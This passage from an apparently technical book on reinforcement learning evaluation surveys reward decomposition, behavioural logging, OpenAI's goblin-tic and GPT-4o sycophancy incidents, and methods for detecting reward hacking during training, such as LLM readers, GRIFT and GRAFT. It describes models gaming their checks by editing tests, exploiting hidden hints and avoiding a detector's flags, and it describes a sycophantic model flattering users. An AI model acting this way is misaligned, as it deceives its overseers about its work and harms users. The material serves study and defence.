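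The explanation is accurate only if the predictions describe what the agent will actually do. An earlier method called HRA updates each component as if that component alone would choose the next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it on a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. The HRA agent stopped directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its predictions for walking into the wall included both the treasure and the gold, as if it would go on to collect each of them. Taking the treasure ended the episode and ruled out the gold, so walking into the wall always looked better.

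Their own method, drQ, picks the next action with the highest total, then updates every component using that action. They proved that the predictions converge to the correct values for agents that store them in a table. On the grid, the errors of a neural-network version fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a check that HRA learns about as well as an ordinary agent in a task called Highway. This check can't show that the individual predictions are right, because an agent can score well even when they are wrong.

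When Juozapaitis and colleagues decomposed the reward in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated landing task, they found that the agent chose its actions near the pad based on the rewards for speed and distance. The crash penalty had hardly any effect, although they had expected it to matter most. The speed and distance terms are shaping rewards, like the targets in CoastRunners. The agent still landed safely, so the shaping did no visible harm, but the reward curve didn't show how much the agent depended on it.

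They also found HRA predicting large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive. They traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's parameters. Adam produced small positive errors early on, and later updates amplified them. The error would have been hard to notice in the total.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the idea to continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. They measure a component's influence by how much the best small change to the action would differ without it:

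$$I_i = \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i} \rVert = \lambda\,|w_i|\,\lVert \nabla_a Q_i \rVert$$

Here λ is a step size, $w_i$ is the component's weight, and $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total prediction without component i. The second form follows because the two totals differ by $w_i Q_i$. Even a component that contributes a large predicted reward therefore has no influence if its prediction is the same for every action.

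They used this measure on a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forwards, and the robot tended to stand still. Starting the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raising it gradually to 1 improved early progress over ten trials.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared each component's predictions with the returns the agent later received, a check missing from Vizarel's walkthrough. In Lunar Lander, the predictions for the landing bonus were wrong after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime. Adding a timer to those observations improved the predictions.

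They warn that the predictions are only the agent's estimates, and that recalculating them with different weights does not show what a retrained agent would do. The influence measure also needs a critic that predicts the value of individual actions. GRPO has no such critic, so its users need another way to see how a language model earned its score.

### What a behavioural log stores

A behavioural log records each episode, including what the agent did as well as what it scored. Verma kept one for the search agent, with one line of structured text per episode. The main fields, with values from the book's sample line, are:

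| Field | Sample value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Question 1182 from Natural Questions | Comparing results by benchmark |
| Scores, including each reward component | Exact match 0, F1 0.31 | Separating correct answers from bonuses |
| Queries | "capital of burkina", "burkina faso capital city", "ouagadougou" | Finding repeated or wandering searches |
| Tool calls or turns | 3 | Finding wasted effort |
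| Retrieved documents | A list of IDs | Judging the quality of the search |
| Evidence use | Grounded | Distinguishing evidence from memory |
| Failure type | Imprecise extraction | Choosing a repair |

In this episode the agent found the right city but gave its answer as a sentence. Exact match was 0 because the sentence was not identical to the reference answer. F1 was low because it combines the share of the agent's words that are correct with the share of the reference's words that the agent included. If the reference is one word and the agent's answer is six words including that one, the shares are 1/6 and 1, which gives

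$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{6} + 1} \approx 0.29$$

That is close to the logged 0.31. Going by the scores alone, someone would probably conclude that the agent did not know the answer.

The training framework gave Verma's reward function only the agent's text and the reference answer, so the logging code had to extract the searches and results from the text. A bug in that code could corrupt both the log and the reward. Verma advises recording the version of the reward and extraction code with each episode. If there are too many training episodes to keep, the book also suggests logging only a sample of them, but every evaluation episode.

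One list of fields in the book includes the agent's text only as a hash, a short code computed from the text. Hashes can confirm that two texts are identical, but the text can't be recovered from them. Answering new questions about old episodes requires the full text, which a later list in the book includes.

### Equal accuracy, different repairs

Verma's example of two equally accurate agents, one that searches and one that answers from memory, shows what these fields add. With invented figures for 100 questions each, their logs might contain:

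| | Searching agent | Remembering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Correct, with support in the retrieved text | 54 | 9 |
| Correct, without such support | 6 | 51 |
| Questions with at least one search | 97 | 20 |

The accuracy row gives no reason to prefer either agent, but the other rows show that they work differently. A team could then test the agent that answers from memory with questions about events that happened after the model's training data ends.

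The failure types helped Verma work out why the search agent scored lower than the published 3-billion-parameter agent on several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Verma's agent | Published agent | Main failure | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 33.3% | 40.6% | Right evidence, imprecise answer | Stricter extraction of the answer |
| PopQA | 18.5% | 43.5% | Search missed obscure subjects | A better or fresher search system |
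| MuSiQue | 0.0% | 4.9% | Too few linked searches | More turns, or easier questions first |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0% | 27.3% | Multi-step searching got worse late in training | Stop training earlier |

A team that looked only at the scores might have trained the agent for longer. That would do little to improve its results on PopQA, because its search system and fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia do not reliably return rare facts. It could also make its results on 2WikiMultiHopQA worse.

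These repairs are mostly untested suggestions, but one earlier change supports allowing more turns. The agent had been running out of turns on questions that need several searches. Raising the limit to four improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points, though that run also continued training.

A log contains only the behaviour someone chose to record. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases. It learned to send duplicate messages, which a log of messages would show. While investigating by hand, the researchers found that the agent also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A log designed around the reward would probably have omitted the diary. Once they knew what to look for, the researchers could count both kinds of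 duplicate by searching the stored text.

Another weakness of some fields in Verma's log is that they measure the same things as the reward. The grounding score, for example, was high even as the search agent's accuracy fell. A log should therefore include some measures that are not part of the reward.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's chat models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No routine measure tracked this habit, and no evaluation score dropped or training metric spiked as it grew.

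After GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. References to creatures were still too rare to seem alarming, but they increased more with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

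This time OpenAI split the responses by personality, a setting that changes ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as high with this personality as without it ((66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5)). OpenAI had instructed the model to use playful language with this personality, which explained part of the difference. But goblin mentions had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

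OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. OpenAI concludes that the behaviour transferred from one condition to the other, and describes a feedback loop that could strengthen it. The model earns reward for playful answers, some of which contain creature words, so it uses those words more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the words more frequent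 still. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

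### What matched outputs say about cause

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out one simple explanation, that tasks about fantasy tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It also tests for the kind of preference that affects GRPO, a preference between attempts at the same question rather than between questions.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) separates these two kinds of preference. The researchers had a reward model score each response under two prompts that differed only in race or gender, so any difference in reward came from the prompt. Rewards were higher under the white and male prompts. If this constant preference is c, and a response also earns a bonus b under the prompt the policy wrote it for, then the white or male score minus the other score is c + b for responses written for white or male prompts and c − b for the rest. Half the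 gap between these is b, which was about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. The constant preference has no effect under GRPO, but the bonus encourages the policy to tailor its answers to each group.

OpenAI's comparison does not isolate the word "goblin". Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that comparing average rewards with and without a feature also includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany that feature. A language model asked to rewrite each answer and change only the feature tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos. They therefore have the model rewrite each answer twice and compare the two rewrites.

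For example, suppose the word "goblin" adds 0.2 to the reward, tidy formatting adds 0.5, and rewriting always tidies the formatting:

| Version of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Original, with "goblin" | 5.2 |
| Rewritten to remove "goblin" | 5.5 |
| Rewritten again to restore "goblin" | 5.7 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the word lowers the reward by 0.3. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, an increase of 0.2. The method works if the incidental changes are similar in both directions and affect the reward independently of the word. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain a reward model's preferences and uses rewrites to check the explanations.

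The 76.2 percent figure is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how strongly the reward favoured creature words. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets. The smallest number that would produce 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 favouring the words. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favour the words about 1.3 percent of the time. A fluke is somewhat more likely if the staff picked this signal out from many others. Still, there is a good case that the reward strengthened the habit, because it belonged to the personality that produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions.

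Measuring how much this reward contributed would require training two models that differ only in whether they receive it. OpenAI removed the personality, the reward and the creature-filled data, so a decline in later models would not show how much each had contributed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes smaller experiments in which researchers gave an AI judge biases towards particular words, formats, tones or self-praise. With the bias towards particular words, the training reward kept rising on both datasets while the reward without the bias fell or levelled off. Two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset produced no hacking. Some of the models that hacked scored only slightly lower on general tests such as Arena-Hard, which suggests how a habit like the goblins could escape notice.

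It is also unclear why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. Human taste may be one way that a preference for certain words enters a reward. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people preferred text containing words that language models overuse. The paper suggests that evaluators skimming unfamiliar text may treat such words as signs of quality. OpenAI does not say whether human judgements shaped the Nerdy reward.

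### The sycophancy rollback

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI released a more harmful change after its measures looked good. This update to GPT-4o, which reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

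Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, especially those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of them. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. It had to choose between the positive results and the testers' unease, and it decided to release the update.

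The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added such ratings as a reward signal. The tests therefore partly measured something that training was designed to raise.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

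$$0.3(1-w) - 0.5w = 0.3 - 0.8w$$

Raising w from 0 to 0.2 leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.14. Raising it again to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. Testing either increase alone would not have revealed the reversal. OpenAI has not published the real weights or an experiment that tests the changes separately. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

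By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an early trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The new tests did not cover odd vocabulary, and users and staff were again the first to notice the goblins later that year.

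## Detecting reward hacking while training runs

OpenAI traced the goblins only after several models had reached the public. Catching a habit like that during training would take less work, but nobody can read every attempt a model makes. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with 1,088 attempts per step, or 217,600 attempts in all. At two minutes each, one person would need about 7,250 hours to read them, more than three and a half years of full-time work for a fairly small experiment.

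Teams therefore use software to sort episodes, and people read a sample of the ones it picks out. A detector takes in an episode, often from a behavioural log, and returns a score or a flag. The anomaly detectors that Pan and colleagues tested evaluated whole policies instead. The two measures of how well a detector works are the share of hacks it catches and its false-alarm rate, the share of episodes without hacks that it flags.

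| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | The agent's finished work | A second score | Writing the test | Flaws that neither test checks, and lucky guesses |
| Language model as reader | The task, the answer and any tool calls | A probability and reasons | One model call per transcript | Hacks in long transcripts, or ones that look like honest work |
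| Internal signals | The model's activations or gradients | A score | Access to the model, plus some labelled examples | Hacks unlike the examples |
| Training statistics | Numbers the software already logs | One value per step | Almost nothing | Hacks that leave the numbers unchanged |

### A second test

Ward and colleagues used Countdown-Code, a task in which the model must combine a few whole numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model submits a solution and a test file, and it earns full reward if the solution passes that test. Since the model can edit the test file, the researchers use a separate test that it cannot change to check whether the solution is legitimate.

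A gap between two reward scores can have causes other than hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) sorts programs by their training reward and a stricter "gold" reward. A program that scores at least 0.8 on both is robust. One that scores at least 0.8 in training but between 0.1 and 0.8 on the gold reward is "narrow-honest", since it may be a real attempt at the task that fails in some cases. A high training reward with a gold reward near zero is much more suspicious.

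Averaging the second score over many episodes gives a second curve. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) plotted both curves for a maths task and a logic task. On both tasks, training accuracy rose steeply while test accuracy stalled or fluctuated. In the maths task, they had hidden the correct answer in each prompt, disguised as a problem number. After training, the model scored 67.9 percent on test questions that included this hint, but only 5.7 percent of its answers counted as truly correct. The same model trained on prompts without the hint reached 48.4 percent.

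The researchers counted an answer as truly correct only if it stayed correct when they replaced the hint with a wrong one. This test is convincing, but they can use it only if they already know about the loophole.

Held-out scores can also disagree with one another. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator to raise its score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a description. They also tracked three other reward models:

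| Scorer | Accuracy at predicting human preferences | Change in score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | 60.3% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −4.38% |

ICT and HP predict human preferences about equally well, yet ICT rose while HP fell. A team that had held out only ICT would have concluded that training was going well. Ba and colleagues warn that averages can stay misleadingly positive, so they also measure the share of images that improved on every scorer and the share that worsened on every scorer.

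### Language models as readers

A language model can read transcripts much faster than a person and look for problems nobody has written a test for. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compared six inexpensive models on 5,021 transcripts from six public collections. Each model was given the task and the answer, including any tool calls, and returned its reasoning and a probability that the transcript contained reward hacking. AUROC, used earlier for Pan and colleagues' detectors, is here the chance that a model ranks a random hack above a random honest transcript. The other two columns in the table use a cut-off of 50 percent.

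| Reader | AUROC | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 91.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

Grok's figures leave out one of the harder collections, because its provider withdrew the model before the tests were finished.

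These averages hide lower accuracy on long transcripts in which the model uses tools, which matters for training agents. MALT and TRACE consist of such transcripts, and the four strongest readers with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two collections than on the rest. The share of hacks they caught was also about 25 to 28 points lower. The collections differ in other ways too, so length may not be the cause.

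Giving a reader more information can help or hurt. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning that models wrote before answering, AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for a small Qwen reader but fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for the larger Qwen 3.5 Flash. A team that changes what its reader sees should measure the reader's error rates again.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a collection of 517 coding conversations, 249 of which contain no reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and human engineers checked them. GPT-5.2 performed best, with a "detection rate" of 45 percent when it judged conversations one at a time and 63 percent when it judged them in groups.

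The paper's detection rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked conversations and one for honest ones, rather than the share of hacks caught. A detector that raised no false alarms but caught only an eighth of the hacks would score about 45 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved somewhat like this, raising no false alarms but catching very few hacks.

The instructions may explain part of the low scores. In Quan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a much cheaper model than GPT-5.2, was 82.5 percent accurate on MALT and TRACE combined. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have been right about at least 68 percent of the TRACE conversations.

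Comparing conversations helped every model, and GRPO's groups of attempts are well suited to this. The comparison worked best when most of the group was honest, so it should become less useful as a hack spreads. Readers were also much better at identifying mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, than those that depend on context or intent. They sometimes accepted a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted it.

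### Gradient fingerprints

A transcript may look like honest work even when the answer came from a shortcut, so some detectors use signals from inside the model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) records a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, at each token. It converts them into a smaller set of features and trains a classifier to estimate whether the answer is a hack. The classifier's training examples come from two versions of a model, one of which was trained on examples of reward hacking.

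The method that Wang and colleagues propose, GRIFT, uses gradients instead. For each response, it asks how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. The idea is that honest solutions and shortcuts call for different changes, even if they read alike. It works as follows:

1. Collect prompts and responses from a checkpoint.
2. Find the five layers that change the model's internal representation most.
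3. Attach a small set of extra parameters to those layers, and compute the gradient of each response's log-probability for them alone. The model itself does not change.
4. Compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random projection, then scale it to length 1. The result is the fingerprint.
5. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point with the nearest cluster centre.
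6. Have an expert read the 16 responses nearest each centre. The cluster with more honest responses becomes the clean one. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 played the expert.
7. Score every response by its squared distances to the two centres:

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}} + e^{-d_{\text{clean}}}}$$

A response with a squared distance of 0.2 from the hacking centre and 0.8 from the clean centre scores 0.65, so it is probably a hack.

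Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on the maths task with hidden answers, a programming task with similar hints, and AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions on which a model can earn reward by guessing. For maths and programming, they labelled the responses by changing the hint. For AR-LSAT, they used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

They compared GRIFT with two other detectors. CoT-Monitor asks a language model to read the response, an approach from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). The other, TRACE, cuts the written reasoning short at several points and checks how early the model can give a rewarded answer. It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name.

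| Task | GRIFT (F1) | Truncation method (F1) | CoT-Monitor (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | About 80% | About 60% | About 40% |
| Programming | About 80% | About 60% | About 10% |
| Maths, early steps | 67–77% | At most 53% | At most 43% |

CoT-Monitor might have done better with a stronger model to read the reasoning. It used Qwen2.5 models with 72 or 32 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues say its results are not an upper limit for the approach. GRIFT also used the expert in step 6, while the other two methods did not.

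GRIFT's F1 on maths fell from 67 percent at step 15 to 16 percent at step 20, when 92 percent of responses were hacks. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it splits the data badly when nearly every response belongs in one cluster. This may not matter much in practice, since a detector is most useful at earlier steps, and by step 20 anyone who read ten random responses would see the hacking.

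The cluster labels are less reliable than they look. On the programming task, the expert judged 94 to 100 percent of the responses it read from the clean cluster to be honest, but changing the hints showed that only 55 to 59 percent were. GRIFT still separated the two kinds of response, since only about 9 percent of the other cluster was honest, but a team that trusted the clean label would have kept many hacks.

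GRIFT is also slow, taking an average of 2.82 minutes per response when Wang and colleagues timed it. At that speed, a single machine would need over a year to process all the attempts in Ward and colleagues' run, so GRIFT is better suited to checking a sample of them.

### Warning signs in the training statistics

Training statistics cost almost nothing because the software computes them anyway. Verma recommends watching several of them and setting alarm levels before a run starts:

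- Entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Verma considers a steady slide in entropy the best predictor of trouble.
- The spread of rewards within groups, which nears zero as the learning signal runs out.
- KL divergence and the size of the gradient, either of which may suddenly spike.
- For agents that use tools, the share of outputs the software can't parse.

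According to Verma, most failed runs show such signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. This is plausible for runs that collapse, but in a successful hack the reward curve may never break. An alarm is also less useful if healthy runs often set it off. Entropy, for instance, also falls when a model becomes more confident in correct answers.

KL can stay low even when training causes a targeted change in behaviour, as Gao and colleagues noted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a shift to a sycophantic tone. If the starting model used that tone in 10 percent of its answers and the trained model always uses it, that change alone requires a KL of only ln 10, or about 2.3. An increase of that size would be easy to miss in a run where many harmless changes bring KL to 50.

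Answer length can be a clue to reward hacking. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a method in which a teacher model's preferences serve as the reward for a student model. Before training, the researchers sorted the student's answers into ten groups by the advantage the teacher gave them. In a setting that later collapsed, answers in the top group were almost never correct. They were longer and more repetitive than the others, and more of them hit the length limit. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common. In another setting, the answers the teacher preferred tended to be shorter and more often correct.

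More teams could try sorting a batch by advantage before training, a check that takes little effort. But response length alone would not have exposed the hacks that Wang and colleagues studied. At step 10 of the maths run, hacked responses averaged 1,417 characters and honest ones 1,496. On AR-LSAT, hacked responses were slightly longer than honest ones.

### How much to trust a flag

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose 1 percent of episodes are hacks, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 episodes, it flags 90 of the 100 hacks and 495 of the other 9,900 episodes. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15 percent, are correct.

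Detectors look better on benchmarks than they would in a training run where hacks are rare, because about half of the benchmark transcripts are hacks. Assuming an even split, Gemini's accuracy in Quan and colleagues' tests implies that it caught about 89 percent of hacks. If only 1 percent of episodes were hacks, about 29 percent of the episodes it flagged would be hacks. The figure would be about 2 percent for GPT-5 Nano, which has a higher false-alarm rate.

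The trend in flags can still be useful even when most individual flags are wrong. Let h be the share of episodes that are hacks, r the share of hacks that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate. The share of all episodes that it flags is

$$q = rh + f(1-h) = f + (r-f)\,h$$

If r and f stay the same, q rises in a straight line with h:

| Hacks | Episodes flagged | Flags that are correct |
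|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 49% |
| 20% | 22% | 82% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

*SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. If hacks started at 1 percent, this detector would flag about eight times as many episodes by then. Smaller changes are harder to detect. With 1,000 episodes checked at each step, chance alone can move the flagged share by about 1.5 percentage points either way, while a rise in hacks from 1 to 2 percent adds only 0.85 points, so a team would have to combine data from several steps to notice it. Checks also need to be frequent, since hacks took over Wang and colleagues' maths run within 20 steps.

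A change in the detector's false-alarm rate can look like a rise in hacking or hide a real one. The rate can change because training also alters the model's honest answers, perhaps making them longer or less like the answers used to build the detector. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 8.4 percent while hacks stayed at 1 percent, the detector would flag about 9.25 percent of episodes, the same share as if hacks had risen to 5 percent and the false-alarm rate had not changed. If hacks rose from 1 to 5 percent while the false-alarm rate fell from 5 to 1.4 percent, the flagged share would stay at about 5.85 percent.

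Reading some of the flagged episodes can show whether a rise in flags comes from more hacks or more false alarms. If 9.25 percent of episodes are flagged because hacks have become more common, about half of the flags are correct, and a reader would find about 24 hacks in a random sample of 50 flags. If the rate is that high because false alarms have become more common, about a tenth are correct, and the reader would find about 5. Hacks can also become more common while the number of flags stays the same, so it makes sense to read a sample at regular intervals.

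### From observing to training

All these calculations assume that the detector's flags don't affect training. If training penalises flagged episodes, the agent is also optimised to avoid flags, which can then lose their value as evidence. Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT to use flags in training without changing the reward.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, a "retain" set and a "forget" set. Together they add about 0.7 percent to the size of the 8-billion-parameter model. Both sets are active while the model attempts tasks. Attempts that the detector doesn't flag update both sets, while flagged attempts update only the forget set, at twice the usual strength so that the total pressure from training stays about the same. After training, the researchers delete the forget set, along with whatever it has learned.

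GRAFT also changes how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the detector flags the first. Normally their advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. Since the retain set isn't trained on the flagged attempt, its three remaining advantages would add up to −1 and push it away from its own answers overall. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, so the mean becomes 1/3 and the three advantages become +1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, which add up to zero.

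The retain set has to work alone after training, so GRAFT also trains it alone on some extra attempts. In the main experiment, these attempts were on ordinary programming problems with no opportunity to hack.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code with a simple detector that recognised only one of several possible kinds of hack:

| Model | Attempts that hacked |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
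| Ordinary GRPO | A majority |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% |
| GRAFT's added neurons, with flags ignored | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deleting the forget set | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deleting the forget set | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the flagged kind of hack, so a developer who relied on the detector might have concluded that the model was not hacking. In a version of the task where hacking was impossible, GRAFT's final model had a solve rate about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. The fourth row suggests that most of the benefit came from directing the updates, because adding and deleting neurons without using the flags left much more hacking.

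GRAFT also prevented hacks that the detector could not recognise, even though those hacks would have updated the retain set. One possible explanation is that once the model regularly earns full reward through a flagged hack, another kind of hack scores no higher than the rest of its group, so GRPO does little to reinforce it. Ward and colleagues note that this can't be the whole explanation, because in some smaller experiments unrecognised hacks did appear throughout training, and deleting the forget set still reduced them.

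Those smaller experiments used a model with 135 million parameters on six simple tasks. GRAFT left less hacking than penalties did, even when the detector missed 90 percent of the hacks of the kinds it could recognise, but it often did worse on the task. In the arithmetic task, swapping the kinds of hack the detector could and couldn't recognise left the final model hacking about 60 percent of the time. GRAFT can also fail if the model always hacks, because the retain set then contains no honest attempts to learn from.

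Ward and colleagues tried a version of GRAFT on a 32-billion-parameter model that learned by imitating recorded coding sessions. When a prompt told the models to hack, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model did on about 30 percent of tasks. Without that prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage over most alternatives. The comparison used one training run per method and 99 test tasks.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and involved single answers instead of long tasks. The detectors were simple rules with known gaps, and GRAFT might behave differently with a language model as the reader. They also chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. In a version of Countdown-Code where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, a simpler method worked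 as well as GRAFT. That method tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable and removes the instruction afterwards.

GRAFT also changes how to read the reward curve. The curve and the flags recorded during training come mostly from the model with both sets of neurons, which hacked on up to 38 percent of attempts in the Countdown-Code experiment. A team would release the model without the forget set, so the team has to test that version separately.

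## What good reward and good behaviour leave unknown

Suppose the reward curve and a held-out measure both rise, the detectors flag almost nothing, and every episode that people read looks right. The team then has good evidence about how the policy behaves in situations that came up during training, but much less about how it will behave in new ones, because policies that learned different things can behave identically until the situation changes.

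### The coin at the end of the level

In 2021 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, gets past obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then tested the trained agent with the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it tended to run past the coin to the end of the level.

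This is called goal misgeneralisation. Despite a perfect training reward, the agent learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere. It isn't reward hacking, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded only that.

| What the agent learned | Coin at the far right | Coin somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Gets the coin, 10 points | Gets the coin, 10 points |
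| Run to the far right | Gets the coin, 10 points | Gets the coin only if it is on the way |

No training curve could separate the two rows. The probability that a policy π produces a particular episode τ is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\rho(s_0)$ is the chance of starting in state $s_0$ and the last factor is the chance that the game responds with state $s_{t+1}$. If two policies choose their actions with the same probabilities in every state that training can produce, every training episode is equally likely under both. Their average returns therefore match, and so do the spread of returns, the worst cases, the reward components and the videos. Testing on fresh levels wouldn't help if the coin were still at the far right.

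Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in as few as 2 percent of training levels made the failure much rarer. Even then, the overall reward curve would barely show any remaining failure, because an agent that missed the coin in half of those levels would average 9.9 points instead of 10. A separate curve for those levels would show the agent succeeding only half the time, but someone has to think of moving the coin first. That is harder with a language model, whose training tasks may have hundreds of features that always occur together, than in a game with one coin.

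One of those features is the grader, the program or model that assigns the score. In almost every training task, the grader rewards what the designers want, so a model could learn to do what the designers want or to do whatever the grader rewards.

### Whether training makes an agent want reward

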